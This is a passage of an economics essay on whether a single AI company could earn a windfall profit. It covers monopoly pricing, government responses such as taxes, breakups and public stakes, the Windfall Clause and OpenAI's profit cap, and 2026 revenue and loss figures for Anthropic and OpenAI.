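welfare with AI ÷ welfare without AI = (old unit cost ÷ new unit cost)^α × (F ÷ (F + φ))^(α ÷ (σ − 1)) × (new income ÷ old income)

Here α is the share of spending that goes to the first sector, F is a fixed fee each firm pays at home, φ is the monopoly AI provider's access fee, and σ measures how easily consumers switch between products. Suppose α is 0.5 and σ is 3. Welfare rises by 41 percent if AI halves unit costs, with no access fee and no change in income. It falls by 11 percent if the provider's usage fee leaves unit costs only 20 percent lower, its access fee equals F, and payments abroad reduce income by 5 percent. These numbers are invented to show how the terms combine, and in the full model the fees determine income.

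In the model, falling wages also limit what the monopolist can earn, because a firm adopts AI only if it costs less than employing people. Athey and Scott Morton find that the monopolist typically charges as much as it can without driving firms back to hiring workers. A government that caps only one of the monopolist's two fees may achieve little, because the monopolist can raise the other. Athey and Scott Morton suggest open models could restrain such a monopolist.

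### When the second-best model isn't good enough

Nishball and colleagues dispute the claim that competition will remove the labs' profits. They argue that the best model keeps its pricing power because free models are noticeably worse at real office work, regardless of benchmark results. They also argue that no lab has enough computing capacity to serve the whole market, so each can charge according to what its work is worth to customers.

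The capacity argument is weaker over the long term, because suppliers can raise their prices or build more chips. The quality argument doesn't have that problem, because a second-best system that is worth less than it costs to run does not limit what the leader can charge, even if the model itself is free.

But SemiAnalysis may not be a typical customer. It is spending nearly $11 million a year on Claude at its latest rate, and it uses AI for coding and financial analysis, where a slightly better answer can be worth a lot. Garicano and Saa-Requejo have in mind customers such as the tax authority. They also concede that a leading lab might keep improving from use in some fields, including coding, and that a model able to improve itself would be the extreme case. They seem unsure that competition will last, since they recommend that countries such as those in Europe jointly fund an open-weight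 model one or two steps behind the best to keep the market competitive.

### What would decide between them

The two sides mostly disagree about how much more customers will pay for the leader's AI, which benchmark scores do not measure. In the simplified example, a windfall requires a lasting lead worth almost a quarter of the wage across 100 million jobs.

How long it lasts depends partly on how well rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, a method known as distillation. Taboga explains why this may work badly for long tasks. If a copy has a probability ε of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in T steps is

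1 − (1 − ε)^T

If a copy has a one in a thousand chance of departing from the original model's behavior at each step, the chance of at least one departure is about 5 percent over 50 steps and 63 percent over 1,000. After a departure, the copy is in a situation that its training examples did not cover, so it may not recover. Taboga considers it an open question whether this problem will last. If it does, leaders could keep a large advantage in long projects while losing it in short tasks.

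Falling prices would not settle the dispute, because costs can fall faster. Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds in November 2025, and Nishball and colleagues think its margin on them rose because running costs fell even faster. Data on usage at different prices would not settle it either. *State of AI* (2026), a study of a marketplace for AI models, found that a 10 percent lower price went with only about 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. Better models usually cost more, so this comparison mixes price with quality and doesn't establish that customers care little about price.

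Better evidence would come from a leading lab raising the price of an unchanged model while a close rival kept its price steady. If few customers left, the lab's lead would be worth at least the price increase. Profit after research spending also matters, because a lab that has to spend everything it earns on the next model to keep its customers will never report a windfall.

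## The case that governments or earlier promises would claim the money

A company whose lead over its competitors was worth almost a quarter of the wage across 100 million jobs would still have to obey governments. If it collected 1 percent of world output while many people were losing their jobs, it would be an obvious target for governments. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that this combination could create "immense political pressure to tax or expropriate" whatever earned the money. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. He argues that billionaires should support a well-designed progressive tax because otherwise they will get a bad one "designed by a mob".

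Political pressure wouldn't necessarily keep the company below the threshold, though. The Windfall Clause counts profit before income tax, so a government could tax a $1.28 trillion profit at 90 percent and the company would still have earned a windfall. A government could prevent a windfall only by reducing the company's pre-tax profit.

| Measure | Effect on the company's yearly profit before tax |
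|---|---|
| Breakup | Divides it between several companies, and competition between them may shrink the total |
| Price control | Lowers it directly |
| Compulsory licensing | Lowers it as rivals start to use the technology |
| Nationalisation | None, unless the state cuts prices |
| Tax on sales or output | Lowers it, because companies record the tax as a cost |
| Tax on profit | None |
| Public shareholding | None, unless the public owner uses its votes to cut prices |
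| Promised gift | None, if the contract counts profit before the gift |

### Breakups, price controls and nationalisation

The American government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ordered it to split into 34 companies, none of which could earn as much as the whole had. But Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in all the new companies, which at first kept to their old territories and competed little. The shares rose in price, and John D. Rockefeller, the largest shareholder, became richer than before. Breaking up an AI company could likewise end a windfall by the Clause's definition while leaving the same people with most of the money.

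O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that competition law could deal with an AI monopoly. American law allows a company to have a monopoly and charge monopoly prices, as long as it does not engage in anticompetitive conduct, such as driving out rivals by unfair means. If AI is a natural monopoly, one company could take over the market without breaking the law.

When American courts do act, they can also force a company to share its technology. A 1956 settlement required the telephone monopoly AT&T to license its nearly 8,000 existing patents to other American companies without charging royalties, including patents on the transistor, which AT&T's laboratory had invented. The equivalent for AI would be an order to publish a model's weights or let rivals train on its answers, which would turn the leader's product into something like an open-weight model.

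Price controls work faster. In 1974 American producers had to sell oil from existing wells at about $5 a barrel while imported oil cost about $12. The controls kept producers from receiving most of the gain from the Arab oil embargo, but they also gave companies less reason to drill in the United States.

Several governments have gone further and taken over their oil industries. Mexico did so in 1938 and Iran in 1951. Britain responded to Iran's takeover by organising a boycott of Iranian oil, and in 1953 the British and American intelligence services helped overthrow the government. A group of Western companies then ran the industry and split its profits equally with Iran. Saudi Arabia moved more slowly. It bought a quarter of Aramco in 1973, raised its share to 60 percent the next year, and owned all of it by 1980.

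Aramco later earned what is probably the largest profit on record. Nationalisation therefore changed who received the profit without reducing it. O'Keefe and colleagues allow for this by defining a firm broadly enough to include a nation that builds AI. A government that nationalised a leading AI company and kept its prices high could itself earn a windfall.

### Taxes on unusual profits

Governments taxed unusual profits most heavily during the two world wars. Britain introduced a 50 percent duty on profits above a firm's pre-war level in 1915 and had raised the rate to 80 percent by 1917. The United States taxed excess profits at up to 95 percent from 1943, although a ceiling limited a company's total income tax to 80 percent of its profit. By 1943, American companies' combined pre-tax profits had risen to roughly two and a half times their 1940 level, while their after-tax profits had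 risen by little more than half. Most of the wartime gain went to the government, but a threshold based on pre-tax profits would have counted all of it.

Congress created the crude oil windfall profit tax in April 1980, as President Carter was phasing out price controls. Despite its name, it was a tax on each barrel:

tax per barrel = rate × (selling price − base price)

The base price was roughly what the oil would have sold for under the old controls, and the tax rate ranged from 30 to 70 percent depending on the type of oil and producer. If a barrel had a base price of $13 and sold for $30, a large company taxed at 70 percent of the $17 difference owed $11.90. The tax counted as a cost, so it reduced reported profits.

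The tax raised far less than the government expected. Forecasters had projected gross revenue of $393 billion by 1990, assuming oil prices would keep rising. Prices fell instead, and the tax had raised about $80 billion when Congress repealed it in 1988. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, later estimated that the tax had cut American oil production by 1 to 8 percent.

European governments introduced windfall taxes within months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. From May 26, 2022, Britain charged an extra 25 percent on profits from North Sea oil and gas, on top of the usual 40 percent, and later raised the extra rate to 35 percent and then 38 percent. The European Union's levy took at least 33 percent of a company's profit above its own threshold. Both taxes applied to profits companies had already earned, so neither would have kept a company's profits below 1 percent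 of GWP.

The British levy applied only to profits from British waters. BP earned about $28 billion worldwide in 2022 and put the cost of the levy at about $700 million.

### Promising to share before there is anything to share

Companies sometimes try to buy off this kind of pressure. Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits from selling uranium for the first atomic bombs. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, it feared criticism and nationalisation, and in 1946 offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits. Twenty years later the independent Congo took over the company's mines.

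The Windfall Clause would replace such last-minute offers with a contract. The company would sign it with a distributor, an organisation that receives the money and spends it for the public good. If the company refused to pay, the distributor could sue. O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce even a one-sided promise because they have traditionally enforced promises to charities. They also think a court would be unlikely to side with a shareholder who sued to stop the payments, since stopping them would harm the people the contract was meant to help.

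Shareholders could not easily avoid the Clause by selling the AI system to a company that hadn't signed, because the sale price would count as profit under the Clause. Suppose the system is worth $3 trillion to whoever owns it, and the Clause would take two thirds of that, leaving shareholders $1 trillion. If they sold the system for $2 trillion, they would keep only about a third of the price, or roughly $0.7 trillion. They would gain only if the buyer paid more than the system was worth.

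O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that the Clause will never take effect by saying that it is meant for unlikely cases. They think the promise could still do some good by reassuring people who fear such a future. They argue that a likely winner has reason to sign because it would not keep everything anyway, given possible taxes or expropriation, and because a voluntary promise earns it goodwill from staff, customers and governments years before it has to pay.

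They also estimate the cost of signing. They assume a company has a 1 percent chance of owing $488 billion a year forever, starting in 2060, in 2010 dollars. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the promise cost $649 million in 2019, about 60 percent more than the largest corporate donor in the United States gave in cash in 2015. This calculation multiplies each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting. The usual method divides by 1.1 instead, which gives about $1.1 billion, or 2.6 times the donor's gifts.

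The price is low mainly because it assumes only a 1 percent chance of a windfall. With a 20 percent chance, the same promise would cost about $13 billion even by the report's own method. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a company with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign, and call their project time-sensitive. They also argue that signing is evidence that a company doesn't expect a windfall soon, since its directors would otherwise be giving away too much of their shareholders' money.

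No leading AI developer has announced signing the Windfall Clause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, set up the Windfall Trust to design a fund that could receive the money and pay people around the world an income. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* described the trust in late 2024 as still becoming a separate organisation. In a forum post, Valenti, a product manager, says the Clause has "mostly sat on the shelf". He proposes a version that would start when a company's profits reach 0.25 percent of gross world product, alongside a small fee on the electricity that large AI data centres use. He puts this threshold at about three times the largest profits in history, but Aramco's profits passed it in 2022.

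### OpenAI's profit cap

In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at a hundred times their investment and promised anything above that to the non-profit that controlled the company. The cap applied to each investor's total return, so it would not have stopped OpenAI from earning a windfall in any particular year.

In May 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one company might dominate AGI, but no longer did now that there were many strong AI companies. OpenAI completed the change that October, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed it. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

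The cap would give the non-profit more than a 26 percent share only if the company became extremely valuable. Suppose the investors' limits had added up to $2 trillion, an invented figure, and that investors were paid first. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the non-profit would get nothing under the cap and $260 billion from the share. At $10 trillion, it would get $8 trillion under the cap and $2.6 trillion from the share. OpenAI therefore replaced a promise that mattered mostly in a windfall with a share that also has value in more ordinary outcomes.

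OpenAI could make this change because the cap was an agreement between the company, its investors and a non-profit with largely the same board. A Windfall Clause with an independent distributor would be harder to undo, because the distributor would have to agree to any change.

### Public funds and the bills in Congress

AI companies have since put more emphasis on what governments could do. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) collects nine groups of ideas from economists and other experts. For a future with dramatic job losses, it suggests that countries set up sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) to buy stakes in AI. It also discusses taxes on computing power and tokens. Anthropic says such taxes deserve serious study even though they would reduce its own profits, but adds that the paper's ideas aren't necessarily its positions.

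In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that the government increase its support for displaced workers if unemployment reached 5 or 10 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that the latest rate was 4.3 percent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for new taxes and shared ownership only if unemployment reaches an unprecedented level, which it does not specify, and it is less certain about what would work at that level. The triggers for this plan and for the Windfall Clause could be met at different times. One company could earn a windfall while unemployment was still low, or unemployment could reach 15 percent while twenty companies shared the profits.

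In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. The fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and pay its returns directly to citizens. According to The Decoder, the proposal does not explain where the money would come from and leaves that to governments and AI companies. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which introduces the plan, calls the ideas exploratory and a starting point for discussion.

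Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time tax equal to half the shares of every company with at least $200 million in yearly AI revenue. Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants* puts the fund at an estimated $7 trillion and its yearly payout at 5 percent, or more than $1,000 for every American. The payout would total $350 billion a year. Because the fund would own half the shares, covering the payout from dividends alone would require the companies to pay shareholders $700 billion a year, almost twice the combined yearly profit of Alphabet and Nvidia.

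The bill would also give the government voting rights and seats on company boards. Prokerala's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026) reports a warning from the Congressional Research Service that companies or shareholders could challenge the bill as unconstitutional. Public stakes have support in both parties. *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026) reports that about seven in ten Americans in a June survey favoured a fund like the one Sanders proposes. It adds that the Trump administration had made 30 deals worth $27 billion with companies in strategic industries, including share purchases in Intel and U.S. Steel, and that Vice President Vance had suggested extending the approach to AI. Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, points out that income from these shares has no assigned use, so nothing would direct it to people who lose their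 jobs to AI.

A government that owns half of a company gets half of its profits, which gives it a reason not to break up the company or cap its prices. A government that would receive part of a windfall could therefore be less willing to prevent it.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is closer to prevention. Any AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, renewable every ten years. It could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both, and could not own businesses in industries such as banking, retail and pharmaceuticals. That would keep an AI company from earning a windfall by buying up other industries. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't define an AI company and is a framework she has not yet introduced as a bill.

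None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. But President Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's forecast, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), describes the scope and timing of any new laws as uncertain.

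### What existing taxes would collect

Dynan and colleagues estimate how AI could affect the American government's finances over thirty years if tax and spending laws stay as they are. In the first of their four scenarios, productivity grows half a percentage point faster each year and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the second, only the richest fifth of households gain. The third adds job losses, some of them lasting. In the fourth, productivity grows a full percentage point faster, AI displaces 6 percent of workers, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth.

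Federal debt is about 101 percent of GDP in 2026, and the Congressional Budget Office projects that it will reach 175 percent in three decades. The first scenario lowers that projection by 39 percentage points, and the fourth lowers it by 49. If the extra income in the fourth scenario went to the richest fifth as wages as well as profits, the reduction would be 94 points. The government collects much less when the income goes only to capital because it taxes capital more lightly than wages.

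Their estimate of that tax rate distinguishes between normal returns and economic profit. Income from new investments that earn only a normal return faces a rate of about 10 percent, partly because companies can deduct the cost of equipment quickly. Income from existing assets and economic profit faces the 21 percent corporate tax and then an average of about 9 percent on shareholders' gains:

1 − (1 − 0.21) × (1 − 0.09) = 0.28

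At these rates, the United States would collect about $360 billion from a $1.28 trillion profit if all of it were economic profit, and about $130 billion if all of it were a normal return on new investment. Both figures assume that all the profit is taxable in the United States and that the shareholders are wealthy Americans.

Even a 100 percent tax on a single windfall at the threshold would not pay for the most ambitious proposals. Dynan and colleagues calculate that giving every American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion. The tax would raise about $3,700 per American.

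They think public shareholdings have advantages over higher taxes. A later Congress could cut a tax rate with a narrow majority, but would find it harder to give away shares. Companies also try to minimise the profit they report to tax authorities, whereas they want to pay their shareholders. But the government would have to decide how to pay for the shares, whether to buy into private companies, and whether to influence how they are run. If it borrowed the money, it would be betting that shares earn more than its debt costs.

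Dynan and colleagues worry that waiting for clear evidence could mean acting too late, because if AI's gains go mainly to the owners of capital, those owners will have more power to block new policies. They suggest starting small now, or passing a law under which the government automatically starts buying shares once capital's share of national income exceeds a set level.

### Whether a government could still act

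Competition cases are slow. Standard Oil had controlled most American refining for about thirty years when the Supreme Court broke it up. The American government sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 a judge ruled that it had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, though he ordered it to share some search data with rivals. Meanwhile, Alphabet's net income rose from $40 billion in 2020 to $132 billion in 2025. An AI leader's profits could grow faster still. Nvidia's quarterly operating income rose by about 75% between January and October 2026.

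The energy levies show that governments can act within three months, but governments already taxed those industries heavily and could add to an existing tax. They could do the same to an AI company by raising the corporate tax rate, unless the company had enough influence to stop them.

O'Keefe and colleagues take that risk seriously, because a company with a windfall would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It could outspend the other side in court, lobby against taxes, or bribe and threaten officials, and it could use the same advantages to escape the Windfall Clause. The researchers suggest giving the distributors shares in the company, making the company pay their legal fees, and giving them access to any AI that would help the company in court. The company might refuse the last of these, since it would have to give an opponent its best system.

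Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer argue in an opinion piece, *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, that the AI industry already has such influence. They say a bill the Senate passed in November 2026, which speeds up permits for energy projects and data centres, amounts to a hidden bailout. They also point to a White House request that month for federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cyberattacks. Governments have other reasons to want more power stations, but Carvalho's scenario, in which AI companies become partners of the state, begins with favours of this kind.

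O'Keefe and colleagues expect most of the tax from a windfall to go to the company's home country, because other countries can't easily tax its profits. This is one of their main arguments for the Clause, because its distributors could spend the money anywhere. An international agreement sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on large companies, but in January 2026 its members agreed to exempt American groups from its main cross-border rules. The tax scholar David Gamage, whose ideas Anthropic includes in its 2025 collection, would instead divide a company's taxable profit according to where its customers are.

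A country can still tax sales to its own citizens. Britain has charged a 2 percent tax on the revenue of large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces since 2020. A company with a 40 percent margin would need $3.2 trillion in sales to earn a windfall, about a tenth of the output of the United States, so it would almost certainly need foreign customers. Their governments could demand lower prices or a share of the revenue in return for access to their markets. But a country that relied on the company's AI system and had no adequate substitute would find it hard to carry out a threat to ban it.

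## What the AI market shows so far

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, the two AI labs whose finances are best known, has yet earned an operating profit over a full year, so governments have had no windfall to tax or prevent. But enough is now public about their sales and costs to test parts of the other two views, which are that a single AI company could earn a windfall profit and that rivals, suppliers and customers would get most of the money.

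### Sales

AI labs usually describe their size by a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025 and $47 billion in late May 2026, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) cites the company's filing with the American securities regulator for later run rates of $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion on October 31.

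OpenAI's run rate is less certain. Press reports had put it near $70 billion, but October 8 investor documents showed almost $50 billion at the end of September, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Blake (2026) in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*. Blake attributes the gap to different ways of counting, not a fall in sales. The run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 percent below OpenAI's internal forecast, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

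The table compares these run rates with the revenue the companies booked. Anthropic's yearly figures come from Financial Express's *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), and its third-quarter revenue comes from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). OpenAI's yearly figures come from TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and its third-quarter revenue comes from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

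| Measure | Anthropic | Share of GWP | OpenAI | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2024 | $386 million | 0.0003% | $3.7 billion | 0.003% |
| Revenue in 2025 | $4.6 billion | 0.004% | $13.1 billion | 0.011% |
| Revenue in July to September 2026, times four | $68 billion | 0.053% | $40 billion | 0.031% |
| Latest run rate | $81 billion | 0.063% | $50 billion | 0.039% |

Together, the two labs have annualized sales of about 0.1 percent of gross world product. A company with a 40 percent profit margin needs annual sales of about $3.2 trillion to earn a windfall, which is forty times Anthropic's run rate.

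Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in ten months. At that pace it would reach $3.2 trillion in about 17 months, in the spring of 2028. But *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue grew by about 144 percent in the second quarter and 47 percent in the third. If the growth rate fell by another fifth every quarter, revenue would level off at about $375 billion a year, or 0.3 percent of 2026 GWP. Growth was faster than that in October, when the run rate rose from $71 billion to $81 billion, a pace of about 48 percent a quarter. The first view therefore requires growth to continue at close to its present rate for at least two more years, and a modest slowdown would prevent a windfall.

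The two companies' figures are not directly comparable because they have historically calculated revenue differently, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Futurum Group says that Anthropic's method makes its headline figures larger. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company that keeps $20, a lab that reports gross revenue counts $100 in sales and $20 in costs, while a lab that reports net revenue counts $80 in sales. The profit is the same either way, so the accounting method affects comparisons of the labs' sales but not how close either lab is to a windfall.

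### Profits and losses

In May 2026, Anthropic told investors to expect revenue of $10.9 billion in the second quarter and its first operating profit, about $559 million. Garicano and Saa-Requejo repeated the Wall Street Journal's warnings that it was unclear how Anthropic had booked its revenue and costs, and that the company expected to return to losses later in the year.

The company's later filings showed second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit of $974 million, both above the forecast. Its unaudited third-quarter accounts showed an operating loss of $567 million, as the Journal's report had suggested.

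| Period | Anthropic's operating result | Per dollar of revenue | OpenAI's operating result | Per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | −$3.0 billion | −$7.72 | not available | not available |
| 2025 | −$8.1 billion | −$1.76 | not available | not available |
| January to March 2026 | −$1.7 billion | −$0.35 | not available | not available |
| April to June 2026 | +$1.0 billion | +$0.08 | −$10.1 billion | −$1.50 |
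| July to September 2026 | −$0.6 billion | −$0.03 | −$10.9 billion | −$1.09 |

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion spent on computing power under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charges, it would have made about $1.4 billion. Nolan reports that the company's adjusted margin, which also excludes share-based pay, fell from 19 percent to 15 percent. Share-based pay doesn't use up cash, but it is a cost to the other shareholders because it reduces their share of the company.

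The company's net loss looks far worse, at $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors could convert into shares. Those notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. Nvidia's gains on shares inflate its profit, so operating income is the better guide for both companies.

OpenAI is much further from profit. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, while its revenue triples to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), citing The Information.

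Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that as Anthropic grew, its revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from about 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. This figure fell in the third quarter because of the expensive short-term contracts.

Future costs are the larger uncertainty. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* puts Anthropic's spending commitments, nearly all of them for computing, at $895.4 billion. About $447.5 billion of that is due before the end of 2030. That averages roughly $105 billion a year, more than the company's run rate in October. Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent, by value, of the contracts in its first filing. These numbers fit well with Garicano and Saa-Requejo's argument that labs must spend what they earn on staying ahead. But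 Anthropic chose to sign the contracts while expecting far higher sales, and computing under long-term contracts costs it less than the computing it rents now.

### Where the profit is now

The companies that supply the labs already earn large profits. *Top economist warns that the AI math doesn’t make sense* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a calculation by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that the average operating margin was 41 percent for makers of chips and equipment and −59 percent for companies that make models and applications. Nvidia alone earns about 0.24 percent of gross world product at its latest quarterly rate, almost four times Anthropic's revenue.

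Slok, however, concludes that the suppliers' profits depend on investors continuing to fund the labs, because the labs pay for chips and data centres partly with that money. OpenAI clearly relies on investors, since it loses more than a dollar for each dollar of sales. Anthropic relies on them less. It brought in about $3.45 billion more cash than it spent on operations and equipment in the first half of 2026. The suppliers' current profits support the view that they can charge more than labs while chips are scarce, but those profits may not last if their customers keep losing money.

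### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led most rankings for about a year after OpenAI released it in March 2023, and no model since has led for nearly as long. Sales now follow model releases closely. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue during 2026, mainly by selling to programmers. OpenAI's revenue then rose by nearly 50 percent in the third quarter, about as fast as Anthropic's, and the launch of GPT-6 in September boosted it further. OpenAI's growth stopped in October and November, largely because GPT-6.2 was disappointing, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources. Anthropic's run rate rose by 14 percent in October alone.

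Customers reward the better model within weeks, so quality matters to them, as the first view requires. But no lab has yet kept its advantage for more than a few quarters.

The gap between closed and open-weight models is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average since 2023, on an index that combines many benchmarks. By July 2026, another estimate put the gap at about eight months, with open models selling for a twentieth of the price. In a reply to Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay, a co-author of one of the European proposals it cites said that Chinese open models were falling further behind, citing an evaluation by the American government's standards agency. The co-author also suspected the models' developers of reporting inflated scores.

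If the gap really grew from three months to eight, that would favour the first view, but the two estimates use different methods. The gap in months is also a poor guide to how much more customers will pay for the leader.

Most of Anthropic's existing customers have stayed. Rijo reports a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, so customers from a year earlier, taken together, now spend nine times as much. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 1,500 at the end of 2025 to more than 11,900 in September. Retention this high is possible only in a very young market, and it would probably have been high even if customers had also been buying from OpenAI.

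Anthropic seems to think that a lasting lead will require AI that speeds up its own development. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the core of the business plan is to have AI build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. In its amended filing, Anthropic warned investors that AI might imminently be accelerating progress dramatically, by the company's own definition. If AI had begun to speed up one lab's work more than its rivals', that lab's lead should be growing, but Anthropic's lead did not grow in the third quarter.

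### Falling prices and expensive models

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen sharply. Stanford's AI Index found that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task.

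The price of the best models has fallen much more slowly. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens when it came out in 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 in 2026. Both trends can continue because customers keep moving to newer models. Competition pushes the price of last year's level of ability towards the cost of running a model that good, while the maker of the newest model can still charge more for its lead.

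Newer models also do more work per request. A chat answer of 500 tokens cost 3 cents at GPT-4's price. A system that writes and tests software for an hour might produce 400,000 tokens, which cost $10 at Claude Opus 4.6's price. The price per token has more than halved, but the bill is over three hundred times larger because the hour of work uses 800 times as many tokens.

Labs and economists therefore can't tell from token prices alone whether competition is reducing lab profits. Anthropic's accounts give a better measure. Between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million, according to Nolan. That is about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue, and total revenue still rose by $5.4 billion. OpenAI has also cut prices, launching GPT-6.1 Terra in October at half the price of two other models in its range, according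 to PYMNTS. Prices are under pressure, but there is nothing yet like a Bertrand price war.

### What AI hardware has to earn

A July 2026 calculation estimates how much Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle need to earn from their AI hardware each year. If they carry out their plans, the five companies will have bought about $2.45 trillion of equipment between 2024 and 2027. The calculation assumes that chips lose 25 percent of their value each year as better ones appear, so the equipment would be worth about $1.67 trillion by the time the last purchases arrive.

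The owners need to recover the yearly loss of value and earn a return on the rest:

required earnings = value of the hardware × (yearly loss of value + required return)

The requirement is $1.67 trillion × 0.25, or $417 billion, with no return to investors, and $1.67 trillion × 0.40, or $667 billion (about 0.5 percent of GWP), with a 15 percent return. Both figures are earnings after running costs such as electricity and staff, but before hardware depreciation. If the hardware lost only 15 percent of its value a year and investors accepted an 8 percent return, the requirement would be $480 billion to $500 billion.

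The labs can't provide anything close to this yet. Even if Anthropic and OpenAI passed on every dollar of their combined $131 billion run rate, and the hardware cost nothing to run, the owners would receive less than a third of what they need to break even. The comparison is a little unfair, because much of the equipment hasn't arrived yet and the owners use some of it for their own products, such as advertising.

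The next step in the calculation is to estimate how much AI would have to save its customers. Jobs that AI could help with pay about $8.46 trillion a year in the United States, so $667 billion is about 8 percent of those wages. If sellers of AI kept a third of what customers saved, the savings would have to reach 24 percent of wages. If they kept 7 percent, Nordhaus's estimate of what innovators capture at first, the savings would have to be $9.5 trillion, more than the jobs pay in total.

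This last step is too pessimistic, because Nordhaus's 7 percent leaves out costs, and $417 billion of the $667 billion is hardware depreciation. The companies also sell outside the United States, which spreads the requirement over a much larger wage bill. But the $667 billion leaves out everything the labs spend on research and staff.

Even if the five companies succeed, their combined profit after depreciation would be about $250 billion a year, a fifth of the windfall threshold. At a 15 percent return, a single company would need about $8.5 trillion of AI hardware to earn a windfall, five times what all five combined are expected to own.

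### Signals in the national accounts

Company accounts show who profits now. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, look for wider signs of who gains from AI in the statistics that countries use to calculate GDP. They treat AI as a kind of capital made up of software, data and computing power, and propose two signals. One is its rental price, which is what a firm pays to use a given amount of AI for a year. The other is the income that goes to AI's owners compared with the income that goes to workers. A standard model connects them:

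AI's income ÷ wages = constant × (wage ÷ rental price of AI)^(σ − 1)

The exponent depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace workers with AI. Suppose AI's rental price halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 2, the income of AI's owners doubles relative to that of workers. If σ is 0.5, it falls by 29 percent relative to that of workers, because firms don't buy enough extra AI to make up for the lower price. Cheaper AI therefore raises its owners' income relative to workers' only if firms can readily replace workers with it.

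As in the hardware calculation, the rental price has to cover the owner's required return, the wear on the asset and any fall in its price relative to other prices. The draft gives the last term a minus sign, but its derivation gives a plus, because an owner has to charge more rent for an asset that will soon be worth less.

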